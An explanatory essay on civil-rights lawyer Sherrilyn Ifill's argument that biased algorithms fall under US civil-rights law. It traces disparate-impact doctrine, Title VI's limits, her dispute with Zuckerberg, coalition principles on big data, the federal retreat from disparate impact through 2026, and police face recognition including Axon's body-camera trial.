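# Sherrilyn Ifill on biased algorithms as a civil-rights matter

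## Ifill's argument and the law behind it

Sherrilyn Ifill is an American civil-rights lawyer who argued that bias in software falls under US civil-rights law, and that the companies selling the software share the duty to prevent it. From 2013 to March 2022 she was president and director-counsel of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), which brings civil-rights cases. Thurgood Marshall, later the first Black justice of the Supreme Court, founded LDF in 1940 within the NAACP, an older membership organisation. The two have been fully separate since 1957 (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, *LDF Responds to Facebook's New Policy on False Voter Information*, 2018). Ifill first worked at LDF as a voting-rights lawyer in the late 1980s, then taught law for two decades before returning to lead it. According to Howard University (2026), she now holds a chair in civil rights at its law school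 and directs a centre there on the Fourteenth Amendment.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and Title VI

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination, and the history of the Duke Power Company shows both. Until 1965, the company openly restricted Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the labour department, where every job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. This is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race, or a close stand-in for it.

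The company gave up that practice as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, but it required a high-school diploma of anyone who wanted to move out of the labour department. The diploma rule did not mention race, but in the 1960 census 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. White employees without diplomas were already doing the better jobs satisfactorily. LDF lawyers took the workers' case to the Supreme Court. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971) the justices held unanimously that an employer may not use such a rule unless it relates to the job. This kind of discrimination is called disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a protected group (one defined by a trait on which the law forbids discrimination) from a rule that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Even a job-related rule can be unlawful if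 the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that meets the same need with less harm to the group.

Griggs was a case under Title VII, the part of the 1964 Act on employment. When Ifill spoke about AI, she invoked Title VI, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal funds. If Duke Power had run a job-training course on a federal grant and turned Black applicants away, Title VI would have covered the course, and the government could have withdrawn the grant.

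### The interview of 2018

Ifill set out her view of AI most fully in spring 2018, in a podcast interview with Preet Bharara, a former federal prosecutor. The podcast's publisher, CAFE, has the transcript on its website. Much of the conversation was about two Black men whom police had arrested at a Philadelphia Starbucks while they waited for a colleague. Ifill was advising Starbucks on anti-bias training, and she had been explaining why people who believe in racial equality still carry biases they do not notice. Bharara then asked what worried her about AI.

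Ifill began by arguing that the humans who program and manage AI systems pass on their own prejudices to them, even though people regard AI as "quintessentially neutral" and untouched by history. Her example was face recognition software, which identifies a person by comparing an image of their face with stored images. She cited recent reports that it had difficulty with African American and Asian American faces. When Bharara asked whether this came from a lack of diversity among the designers, she agreed and added the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out".

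The danger, for Ifill, was that prejudice built into software gains the authority of science, and the public presumes that the technology has removed it. People are less likely to ask for an explanation of a computer's score than of a manager's hunch.

Ifill then raised the problem of proof. She said courts do not yet have standards for implicit bias, the kind a person holds without knowing it. Bias in a program is even harder to trace than bias in a person. She also suggested that manufacturers may be offloading their own biases onto the police forces that buy from them, which she said was "almost creating a framework for bias in which no one is responsible".

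As a remedy, Ifill argued that government should use its power to regulate and that Title VI should bind companies that receive government benefits. Companies could also act on their own, out of civic duty or because it is good business. She said the people who make and sell AI should answer to a code of ethics, as judges and lawyers do. Some 40 civil-rights groups had made the same demand to the ethics board of Axon, a police supplier. She based her case on history, arguing that the country had fought a civil war over these issues and then lived through a civil-rights movement that produced the statutes, and that technology companies were not exempt from them.

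The first step of the argument is looser than the rest. Suppose that in 1966 Duke Power had trained a model on its own personnel files to predict who would do well in skilled jobs. The files would have held almost no examples of Black workers succeeding in those jobs, because the company had kept them out. Even unprejudiced programmers could have built a model that restored that exclusion. "Garbage in, garbage out" describes this case, but a more diverse team of designers would not necessarily fix the problem, and somebody would have to check the model's results by race.

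Her conclusion that no one is responsible also depends on which kind of discrimination a plaintiff can allege. Disparate treatment usually requires proof of a motive, which a plaintiff may never find with only a program to examine. Disparate impact requires no such proof, so an employer that ranks applicants with a biased model is liable for the results, as Duke Power was for its diploma rule, no matter who wrote the code. The gap Ifill described is therefore widest where disparate-impact law does not apply or where the injured person has no right to enforce it.

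### Discretion and the case for software

Earlier in the interview, Ifill had called discretion "the fertile soil of bias". She said that bias can enter wherever an employee can choose whether to call the police, and that a written policy leaves less room for it. This seems to be an argument for software, because a program applies one rule to every applicant, without personal dislike.

Bharara did not put this to her, but her remarks point to an answer. When a company buys software, discretion moves to the people who choose the data, the outcome to predict and the passing score, and their choices affect everyone the software evaluates. Ifill's advice to Starbucks also went beyond rules. She wanted the executives trained before the staff, anti-bias training for every new employee, and monitoring to find out whether any of it worked. "We're not trying to turn everybody into robots", she said.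 A policy that nobody examines because everybody assumes it is neutral would not meet the standard she set for Starbucks.

Defenders of algorithms have a serious reply to her point about proof. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues argue that the human mind is harder to inspect than an algorithm. A manager who rejects a Black applicant can give a false reason, or may not know the real one. An investigator can examine an algorithm's data and the goal its designers set, change one fact about an applicant, and run the decision again.

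Some evidence also suggests that prediction software could do better than people. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated bail decisions on past cases from New York City. They estimated that following an algorithm's predictions instead of the judges' decisions could have cut the number of defendants jailed by up to 42 per cent with no increase in missed court dates, and could also have reduced racial disparities. A court that adopted such a tool might use it differently from the way the simulation did.

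The defenders seem to have the stronger argument about proof when outsiders can open and test the software, but their case is much weaker when the maker keeps the data and code secret. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues accept that the benefits depend on laws requiring records and access. This is close to Ifill's demand for regulation, but they disagree with her about whether a well-regulated algorithm is a danger to contain or an improvement on the supervisor at Starbucks.

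### How far Title VI reaches

Ifill said that Title VI should bind AI companies "to the extent" that they receive government benefits, and that many of them do. The statute is narrower. It applies to a "program or activity receiving Federal financial assistance", which includes grants, loans, donated or discounted property and the loan of federal staff, but not ordinary sales to the government at market price. The Act also expressly excludes contracts of insurance and guaranty. It is doubtful whether tax relief counts. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a school's tax exemption was not federal financial assistance under Title IX, the sex-discrimination law that Congress modelled on Title VI.

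Benefiting from federal money is also different from receiving it. In Department of Transportation v. Paralyzed Veterans of America (1986), a disability case that depended on the same wording, the Supreme Court held that airlines did not become recipients by using airports built with federal grants. Similarly, when a police department uses a federal grant to pay a software vendor, the department is the recipient and the vendor is ordinarily a contractor. Even if a company does receive a grant, Title VI may not cover the whole company. Under a 1988 amendment, when a private firm outside fields such as education, health care and housing receives aid for a particular project, Title VI generally covers only the plant or facility that received the aid.

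Title VI therefore applies more directly to the public bodies that buy AI than to the firms that sell it. A police department keeps its own duties under the statute even when it contracts out a decision. But Ifill wanted the statute to cover the manufacturer, and the department's duties do not extend it that far.

The other limit is on who can sue. Alabama gave its driving-licence test only in English, and Martha Sandoval brought a class action arguing that the policy discriminated by national origin. The state agency received federal funds, and regulations under Title VI forbade recipients to use methods with a discriminatory effect. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) the Supreme Court ruled against her by five votes to four. The majority held that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that private people may sue over such discrimination but not to enforce the regulations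 on disparate impact.

After Sandoval, a person with evidence of discriminatory effect but not intent could still complain to the funding agency and hope that it would investigate. The recent federal retreat from disparate impact has narrowed that route. If police arrest a Black man after software matches him to the wrong face, he would have to show under Title VI that somebody discriminated on purpose, but on Ifill's account the bias may have entered the code without anyone noticing. The law she named therefore leaves him close to the position she complained of, with no one to hold responsible. Employment and housing law are more useful against biased algorithms because private plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under both.

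Ifill said companies *should* be bound, and she was speaking to a general audience. Her remark makes sense as a proposal to extend the duties in Title VI to firms that profit from public money, but it was too broad as a description of the law in 2018.

### The dispute with Mark Zuckerberg

Ifill addressed the duties of technology companies again in October 2019, this time in an argument about the purpose of the civil-rights movement. On 17 October Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, defended the company's refusal to fact-check political advertisements in a speech at Georgetown University. Facebook's *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019) reproduces the speech.

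Zuckerberg argued partly from history, saying that giving more people a voice has gone together with including more people in society. He quoted Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, on free expression as "the great moral renovator of society", and recalled that Alabama had jailed Martin Luther King for a peaceful protest. He argued that governments restrict speech in tense times, and that the restrictions often hurt the minorities they are meant to protect. He cited British speech rules that had affected poorer people more, because they did not express themselves in the elite style. Without using the term, he was making a disparate-impact argument against tighter moderation.

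Zuckerberg also thought that voters, not a private company, should judge what politicians say, and he noted that Facebook kept a public archive of political advertisements. He argued that a ban on them would favour incumbents and leave the company to draw an arbitrary line between candidates and causes. He allowed exceptions for incitement to violence, imminent harm and voter suppression.

Ifill answered almost at once in the Washington Post with "Mark Zuckerberg Doesn't Know His Civil Rights History". She wrote that the movement fought for the full citizenship and human dignity that the Fourteenth Amendment had promised Black people, and was "not fought to vindicate free speech rights under the First Amendment". Connecticut Public's *Howard University opens the 14th Amendment Center for Law & Democracy* (2025) summarises the Fourteenth Amendment, which dates from after the Civil War, as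 making everyone born or naturalised in the United States a citizen with a right to equal protection and due process. Townhall's *Facebook, Free Speech and the Fragility of the NAACP* (2019), a hostile column, quotes her further arguments that King had been the target of hate-fuelled disinformation of the kind now found online, and that a misinformation campaign using Facebook had targeted African Americans more than any other voters. Ross (2019), in *Civil rights leaders rebuke Zuckerberg's free speech address*, reported that King's daughter Bernice made a similar complaint about the speech.

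Neither the First nor the Fourteenth Amendment binds a private company, and Zuckerberg acknowledged this about the First. He and Ifill disagreed about which tradition Facebook should take as its model. Following the First Amendment would mean worrying about speakers the company silences, while following the Fourteenth would mean worrying about citizens whom lies have kept from voting.

Quillette's *Mark Zuckerberg and the Changing Civil Rights Movement*, which mistakenly calls Ifill president of the NAACP, contains the most careful objection. The essay grants that she was "not wrong" about the movement's explicit aim, but argues that King and thousands of others used the First Amendment to pursue the aims of the Fourteenth, and did so out of a real belief in free speech. King held that truth has the advantage in a fair contest of ideas, so the movement tried to make the contest fair. In the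 essay's view, activists today have influence over universities and social-media companies and are tempted to shut their opponents out instead.

Randolph May, who runs a free-market think tank, made the point in legal terms in the Washington Examiner's *Free speech and civil rights are inextricably intertwined* (2019). He cited NAACP v. Patterson (1958) and NAACP v. Button (1963), in which the Supreme Court used freedom of speech and association to protect the NAACP from Alabama and Virginia. These are strong examples, but they do not separate the First and Fourteenth Amendments as neatly as May implies, because the First restrains the states only through the Fourteenth, as the Court said in the Alabama case.

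The critics are right that the movement could hardly have succeeded without free speech, and Ifill's sentence, on its own, underrates that. But this does not mean that a company must carry false advertisements from politicians. The cases May cites restrained state governments that were trying to break up an organisation, so they are of little help in deciding which paid advertisements a private platform should accept.

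LDF also made practical demands of Facebook, with which it had been discussing voter suppression on the platform since 2017. Four days after the Georgetown speech, it was one of five lead signatories, with 41 other organisations, of a letter to Zuckerberg. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a national coalition of civil-rights groups, published it as *Letter Urging Facebook to Protect Civil Rights* (2019). The signatories asked Facebook to restore fact-checking for politicians, and to label or demote posts that broke its rules but had overriding news value. They also wanted a civil-rights office under a senior executive to test new products before release, and an independent ombudsman who would report to the board.

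A passage on advertising comes closest to the 2018 argument. Facebook had stopped letting advertisers discriminate in housing, employment and credit only after lawsuits and a settlement. The signatories wrote that research suggested Facebook's algorithms probably still delivered ads in a discriminatory way, even when the advertiser had not asked for it. As with the diploma rule, a neutral instruction produces an unequal result. The groups asked for enough transparency about ad delivery to find and correct such effects.

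Ifill was not satisfied with Facebook's recent changes. After a call with the company's leaders in July 2020, she and Vanita Gupta, then head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, called the changes "incremental", according to the coalition's *Readout of Civil Rights Leaders Call with Facebook* (2020). Their complaint that day was about hate speech and voter disinformation. The next day, the coalition listed algorithmic bias among the harms that a civil-rights audit of Facebook had exposed, in a statement that LDF also issued.

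### Since 2022

LDF continued to deal with Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, after Ifill left. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme, which Zuckerberg said had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). Ifill's successors then withdrew LDF from Meta's outside advisory group on civil rights, according to Capacity Media's *Meta slammed over DEI and moderation cuts* (2025).

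Limited searches of the web and the news found no statement by Ifill about AI since she left LDF, though she writes a newsletter and lectures often, so she may well have made one. Her argument about algorithms is best dated to 2018–2022, before chatbots came into general use, and she may see the matter differently now. She still works on the Fourteenth Amendment. She directs a centre that Howard opened in March 2025, and she said in a lecture at the University of Maryland that the amendment's promise of due process extends to every person, including migrants.

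## The coalition's principles of 2014 and 2020

When Ifill spoke to Preet Bharara in 2018, other civil-rights groups had been making a similar case for four years. In January 2014 President Obama ordered a 90-day review of big data, the collection and analysis of very large amounts of information about people. On 27 February the Leadership Conference and 13 other organisations published *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data* because they wanted the White House to hear from their communities before it issued its report. According to the Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), national civil-rights organisations had never before spoken publicly about what privacy and big data meant for people of colour, women and other disadvantaged groups.

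LDF was not among the 14 signatories, though Ifill had led it for about a year. The NAACP, a separate organisation, signed, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Urban League. The coalition gave no reason for LDF's absence. The absence may mean little, because the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, now a leading campaigner on AI, did not sign either.

### The five principles of 2014

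The signatories first demanded an end to "high-tech profiling". New surveillance tools could assemble a detailed picture of any person or group, so the signatories wanted clear limits on the tools and audits of their use.

The second principle concerned automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that software makes or strongly shapes, such as a loan denial. The signatories wrote that computerised decision-making in employment, health, education and lending "must be judged by its impact on real people". They warned that a system that does not account for existing disparities can easily reinforce them, and they suggested independent review as a safeguard.

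The third principle would still require police to get search warrants or face some other independent check, and would not allow government databases to erode privacy or freedom of association. The fourth would give people control over what companies collect about them, such as a minute-by-minute record of their movements, and would require a judge's approval before the government got non-public information. The fifth would let people see the data behind important decisions about them and correct mistakes in it.

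Ifill's later argument is closest to the second principle, that a system should be judged by its results, as the Supreme Court judged Duke Power's diploma rule. But the principle is vaguer than disparate-impact law, because the signatories did not explain how to weigh a harmful impact against a legitimate purpose.

### What changed in 2020

On 21 October 2020 the coalition published a new version with six principles and 26 signatories. Open MIC's *Civil Rights Leaders Announce Principles to Protect Civil Rights and Technology* (2020) reproduces it. This time LDF signed, as did the NAACP. Twelve of the original 14 organisations returned, two of them under new names, and many of the new signatories were technology groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn.

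The biggest change from 2014 to 2020 is that the coalition became willing to reject a technology outright. In 2014 the signatories mostly assumed that companies and police would use the new tools, and asked for limits, audits and independent review. In 2020 they wrote that some surveillance tools should never be used, and that it is best not to automate many high-stakes decisions at all.

In 2020 the coalition also added housing, immigration and criminal justice to the four fields of 2014. It now wanted people to judge these systems "even primarily, by their impacts". It replaced its earlier call for independent review with calls for new legal protections, a fair appeals process for any technology with serious consequences, and strong enforcement. It also added a principle that technology should improve people's lives, for example through better internet access, as well as avoid harm, and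 that designers should consult the communities most affected.

Unlike the 2014 principles, the 2020 text has no explicit right to correct inaccurate data, though an appeals process might partly serve that purpose. It also omits the 2014 statement that collecting data is essential for documenting inequality. That omission matters because the coalition wants to judge systems by their impact, and nobody can measure a model's effect on Black applicants without knowing, or at least estimating, which applicants are Black. The Leadership Conference made the point again in a letter to the White House a year later.

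The objection that Kleinberg and colleagues raised about human judgement applies to the coalition's willingness to refuse automation. If their bail simulation was right, keeping software out of the courtroom would leave some defendants in jail whom a judge could safely have released. The signatories did not ask for a comparison between the tool and the person it would replace, and a rule against a tool is hard to defend without one. Their position is stronger for surveillance, where the alternative is often not to watch people at all.

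LDF adopted the 2020 principles under Ifill, but they are not her own words. An October 2021 letterhead lists her on the board of the Leadership Conference, the coalition that convened the groups that adopted them (Leadership Conference, 2021). The letterhead does not show when she joined, and a board seat is not evidence that she helped write the principles.

### Citation and legal effect

The White House cited the 2014 principles in its report, *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, which also recommended steps against algorithmic discrimination. The citation was a success for a coalition that had formed around the review, but it did not require anyone to follow the principles.

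In 2019 the coalition tried to turn the principles into law. The Leadership Conference's *Address Data-driven Discrimination, Protect Civil Rights*, a letter from 43 organisations, asked congressional leaders to make any new privacy statute consistent with all five principles. Neither LDF nor the NAACP signed it. The signatories also demanded that individuals be able to sue, a demand missing from the 2014 text. They argued that marginalised communities had never been able to rely on the government to protect their rights, which is why most civil-rights laws let people go to court themselves. Since *Sandoval*, individuals had been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

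In the October 2021 letter, which LDF did sign, the groups complained that President Biden had no public agenda on AI and civil rights. A year later the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and advocates pointed out that much of it built on their recommendations. Yet the Leadership Conference's *Reflections on Civil Rights and Our AI Future* concedes that the Blueprint was a set of principles, "not policy or concrete protections".

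Biden's executive order of February 2023 went further by defining algorithmic discrimination and instructing federal agencies to protect the public from it. Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

The coalition therefore mostly influenced how officials described the problem. The power to impose penalties for biased algorithms came from older statutes. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), federal agencies declared that existing law applied to automated systems as it did to any other practice.

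The Leadership Conference opened a Center for Civil Rights and Technology in September 2023, and its recent publications address companies more directly. In *Our Tech, Our Future* (September 2026), Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues presented civil rights as a source of growth and trust. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) until 2025, advised employers to test hiring tools on their own data and keep monitoring them after adoption. The advice is sensible, but employers can ignore it unless a law requires them to follow it.

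### The impact test in housing

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforced such a law, the Fair Housing Act. Under HUD's 2013 rule, a tenant who brings a disparate-impact claim must first show that a particular policy causes a discriminatory effect. The landlord must then prove that the policy serves a substantial and legitimate interest. If the landlord succeeds, the tenant can still win by showing that another policy would serve the same interest with less harm. The Supreme Court confirmed in Inclusive Communities (2015) that the Act covers disparate impact.

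In August 2019 HUD (2019) proposed a stricter version, with special defences for algorithms. Politico's *HUD proposes rule setting higher bar for housing discrimination claims* (2019) explained that a landlord or lender could defeat a claim by producing the model and showing that its inputs were not stand-ins for a protected trait and that it predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk. They could also defeat it by showing that a recognised outside company had built the model, or that a neutral expert had validated it.

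The first defence conflicts with the coalition's principle because it depends on what goes into a model rather than on the model's effects. The second comes close to the arrangement Ifill had feared, in which no one is responsible. HUD argued that suing the designer could remove a bad model from the whole industry, while suing one landlord removes it only from that landlord's business. This argument would be persuasive if tenants could easily find and sue the designer. HUD (2019) said the change would better reflect the 2015 ruling and reported that Ben Carson, then the housing secretary, defended the proposal as a gain in legal clarity.

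Civil-rights groups immediately opposed the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance warned that it could "effectively immunize such covert discrimination by algorithm" (NFHA, 2019). Writing for Upturn, Rieke, Koepke and Janardan (2019) argued in *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact* that plaintiffs would lose much of their power to challenge the effects of models.

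On 16 August, LDF, under Ifill, promised to fight the proposal and called disparate impact a critical tool against housing discrimination (LDF, 2019). That statement came from the organisation, and Ifill's own surviving comment from those months concerns a different HUD rule, on the duty of cities to address segregation. In LDF's *HUD's Newly Proposed Fair Housing Rule Eliminates Municipal Requirements*, she argued from history, as she had about AI, recalling that Congress had passed the Fair Housing Act a week after Martin Luther King's assassination.

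HUD finalised a revised rule in 2020 that left out the defence for models built by outsiders, but a federal court blocked the rule before it took effect. In 2023 HUD reinstated the 2013 rule.

In a lawsuit from those years, two Black women who paid rent with government vouchers used the impact test against SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants. Its algorithm relied heavily on credit history and eviction records and ignored the vouchers, although these guarantee most of the rent. SafeRent argued that it was not a landlord and did not make the housing decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed the disparate-impact claim to proceed. SafeRent settled the following year for more than $2 million. To bring the claim against the software's maker, the plaintiffs did not have to show that a programmer was prejudiced or that the company received federal money.

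### The federal retreat since 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The results differ by field because an executive order can change what agencies do but not the laws Congress has passed.

The change is already large in programmes that receive federal funds. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department rescinded its own provisions in June 2026. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the same step for schools in July. These changes weaken complaints to funding agencies, the route that Sandoval had left open. For example, the Justice Department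 funds many police forces, and someone harmed by biased police software can no longer rely on the department's disparate-impact rule.

HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete its disparate-impact rule and leave the matter to the courts. In August it proposed to remove disparate impact from its Title VI regulations as well. Neither proposal was final when comments closed on 9 October. By then HUD had dropped investigations and withdrawn guidance, so it had largely stopped enforcing the rule, which was still in force. Tenants can still sue because the 2015 ruling stands. But Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, notes that judges would have to work out the standard without HUD's framework, and tenants would have to pay for cases the government once brought.

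The Justice Department turned to employment in June 2026 with a legal opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unlawful because they pushed employers towards racial discrimination. According to its summary of the opinion, an employer need only show that a test is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. A rejected applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that would cause less disparity.

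This would be a heavy burden for an applicant rejected by a hiring model. Applicants rarely know which feature of the model lowered their score, and they would probably need the employer's data to propose a better model. The opinion does not bind the courts, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain available.

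The rules on credit have changed most. Since 1977 Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included the view that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau replaced this with a statement that the Act does not provide for such a test. It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision of lenders and was looking for direct evidence of intent to discriminate, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

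The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs, including SolasAI, a company that helps lenders find bias in their models, sued in May. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects written arguments to run until 12 January 2027. It says the Supreme Court might well side with the bureau, because the credit statute lacks the wording on which disparate-impact claims usually rest. The Fair Housing Act gives mortgage applicants a second law to use, but not applicants for unsecured personal loans, the kind of lending at issue in LDF's audit of Upstart.

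### The case for and against the retreat

HUD (2026) gives the administration's reasons in its August proposal. Citing Sandoval, it argues that an agency may not forbid by regulation what Title VI itself permits. Its constitutional objection is that an organisation afraid of liability for unequal results will start to count people by race and may then adjust its decisions to even out the numbers, which would itself be racial discrimination. HUD also cites the cost of compliance and the confusion of grant recipients who must ignore race while also monitoring it.

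LDF, by then under Ifill's successors, had answered several of these points in its comment on the January proposal. LDF (2026) argued that a difference in outcomes is not enough for liability, because the plaintiff must tie a significant disparity to a specific policy and the defendant can then justify that policy. It added that an executive order cannot override a Supreme Court decision, and that HUD had admitted its proposal would not change anyone's legal obligations. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argued that the standard gives employers a practical reason to check that an AI screening tool measures the skills a job requires. She recalled that the EEOC had used the standard to help women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test it could not connect to the job, though many of them had already done such work.

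The administration has the better statutory argument on Title VI, since Sandoval had already put the regulations in doubt. Its position is weaker on housing, because of the 2015 ruling in Inclusive Communities, and on employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The constitutional worry deserves some weight in all three areas. The Supreme Court warned in Inclusive Communities that loose standards could push housing providers towards quotas.

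For software, much depends on how a company responds to a disparity. A lender that adds points to Black applicants' scores treats people differently by race, while one that chooses, from two equally accurate models, the one with the smaller racial gap still applies the same formula to everybody. The second practice is hard to see as a quota, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

### Congress and the states

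Civil-rights groups have asked Congress to put the impact test into an AI law. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke have reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which would prohibit algorithmic discrimination in housing, jobs, credit, policing and other fields. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Civil Rights Act* describes independent audits before and after a company deploys a high-impact system, notice to the people affected, and enforcement by individuals, states and federal regulators. These provisions would make much of what the coalition asked for in 2020 legally binding.

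The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Stan (2026), in *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*, described biased algorithms as one target of a package that Senator Markey announced in July. Saxena (2026), in *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act, Sen. Markey Now Has a 6-Part*, reported in December that civil rights remained part of the senator's agenda.

LDF and the Leadership Conference have meanwhile been defending the older statutes. In September, they and seven other groups objected to a section of a digital-assets bill that would let financial firms obtain exemptions from existing law for AI test projects. Common Cause and others (2026) warned the Senate that firms could experiment on borrowers and home buyers without fair-lending or fair-housing protection.

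The states can partly replace federal enforcement. Fourteen attorneys general announced on 17 September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to NFHA (2026). But the administration wants to limit the states too. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. Supporters of federal limits also argue that a different rule in every state would burden companies, especially small ones.

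Civil-rights advocates reply that the states are being asked to stand aside while federal agencies withdraw. *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reported this concern in August. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and the dispute remained unresolved in early December 2026.

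## Police face recognition

Ifill used face recognition as her example in the 2018 interview, and LDF opposed it more firmly than any other technology during her leadership. LDF asked Facebook for better rules, but it asked Congress to bar police from using face recognition.

### How a search works

In 2018 a security camera recorded a thief taking watches from a shop in Detroit. An analyst later ran a still from the video through face recognition software, which converts a face into a long string of numbers, compares it with the strings for stored photographs, and ranks the photographs by similarity. The search returned 243 candidates. An old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man who had nothing to do with the theft, came ninth. The analyst thought he was the best match. A security contractor, who had seen the thief only on video, then picked Williams from six photographs.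 In January 2020 police arrested him at home and held him for more than 30 hours.

The analyst had run a one-to-many search, which compares one face with a whole database. (Unlocking a phone by face uses a one-to-one comparison between two images.) The software can return candidates even when the culprit is not in the database. An operator can set a minimum similarity score. Lowering it puts more innocent people on the list (false positives), while raising it makes the software miss more culprits (false negatives).

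The accuracy of a search also depends on the image. In a letter to Congress, LDF (2021) described police searches that used blurry stills, artists' sketches and edited photographs. New York investigators once used Photoshop to combine a suspect's face with part of another person's head. The software cannot distinguish added features from real ones, so it may assign high confidence to a match with a partly fabricated face.

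Race can affect a face recognition search through the software, if it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, and through the database and the cameras. A mugshot database contains photos of people the police have arrested, including people who were never convicted. LDF cited an Amnesty International finding that New York's cameras were concentrated in neighbourhoods that were 54 per cent Black and 30 per cent Hispanic.

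### The letter to Axon

Axon, formerly Taser, is the largest American maker of police body cameras. On 26 April 2018, the day Axon launched an AI ethics board, 42 organisations sent the board a letter, according to the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Groups Urge Strong Ethical Review of Axon's Police Technology*. LDF signed the letter separately from the NAACP, so it states LDF's position under Ifill, though not in her words.

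In its published *Letter to Axon AI Ethics Board regarding Ethical Product Development*, the coalition called real-time face recognition on body cameras "categorically unethical to deploy". It argued that the technology would discourage people from protesting and that its errors would fall unevenly by race. Those errors could be fatal, the coalition said, because an armed officer might act on a false match within seconds. An alert could also lead the officer to see someone as more dangerous than they were. The coalition believed no safeguard could reduce these risks enough.

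Their evidence on race was indirect. They cited a study that found high error rates for darker-skinned women in software that classifies faces, for example by sex. They acknowledged that classifying a face is a much simpler task than identifying a person.

The early meetings of Axon's AI ethics board supported Ifill's worry that nobody takes responsibility for bias. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon began by saying it could not dictate how customers used its products or patrol misuse. The board disagreed, pointing out that Axon designs the products and can build in limits and audit trails. Most of the civil-liberties and racial-justice figures Axon invited to join the board had declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

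In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and that it should not be used there until it at least performed equally well across races and sexes. Unlike the coalition, the board left open whether a better system could ever be ethical. The board asked Axon to commit to not developing any face-matching products.

Axon promised less than that. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. The Policing Project, a New York University centre that supported the board, writes in *Axon AI Ethics Board* that Axon made a broader promise not to develop such products, but only "given the current state of the technology".

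### The trial in Edmonton

Axon kept the narrower promise for six years. In December 2025 it began a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the technology had become much more accurate and that Axon had continued laboratory research since 2019. Whether Axon also kept the broader promise depends on whether that research counts as development.

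About 50 officers wore the cameras, according to the Associated Press (2025). The software looked for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and another 724 wanted on serious warrants. Trained staff reviewed the matches later at the station, so officers did not learn of them on the street. The trial therefore did not do what the coalition had condemned, but the police said a later version might warn officers of a dangerous person nearby.

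Such a version would have to be extremely accurate. If the cameras scanned 10,000 faces in a day, including one listed person's, and the software wrongly flagged one innocent face in every thousand, the police would get about ten false alerts for each true one. Smith wrote that Axon sets its system to keep false matches very rare, even if it misses some people on the list. But the company told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

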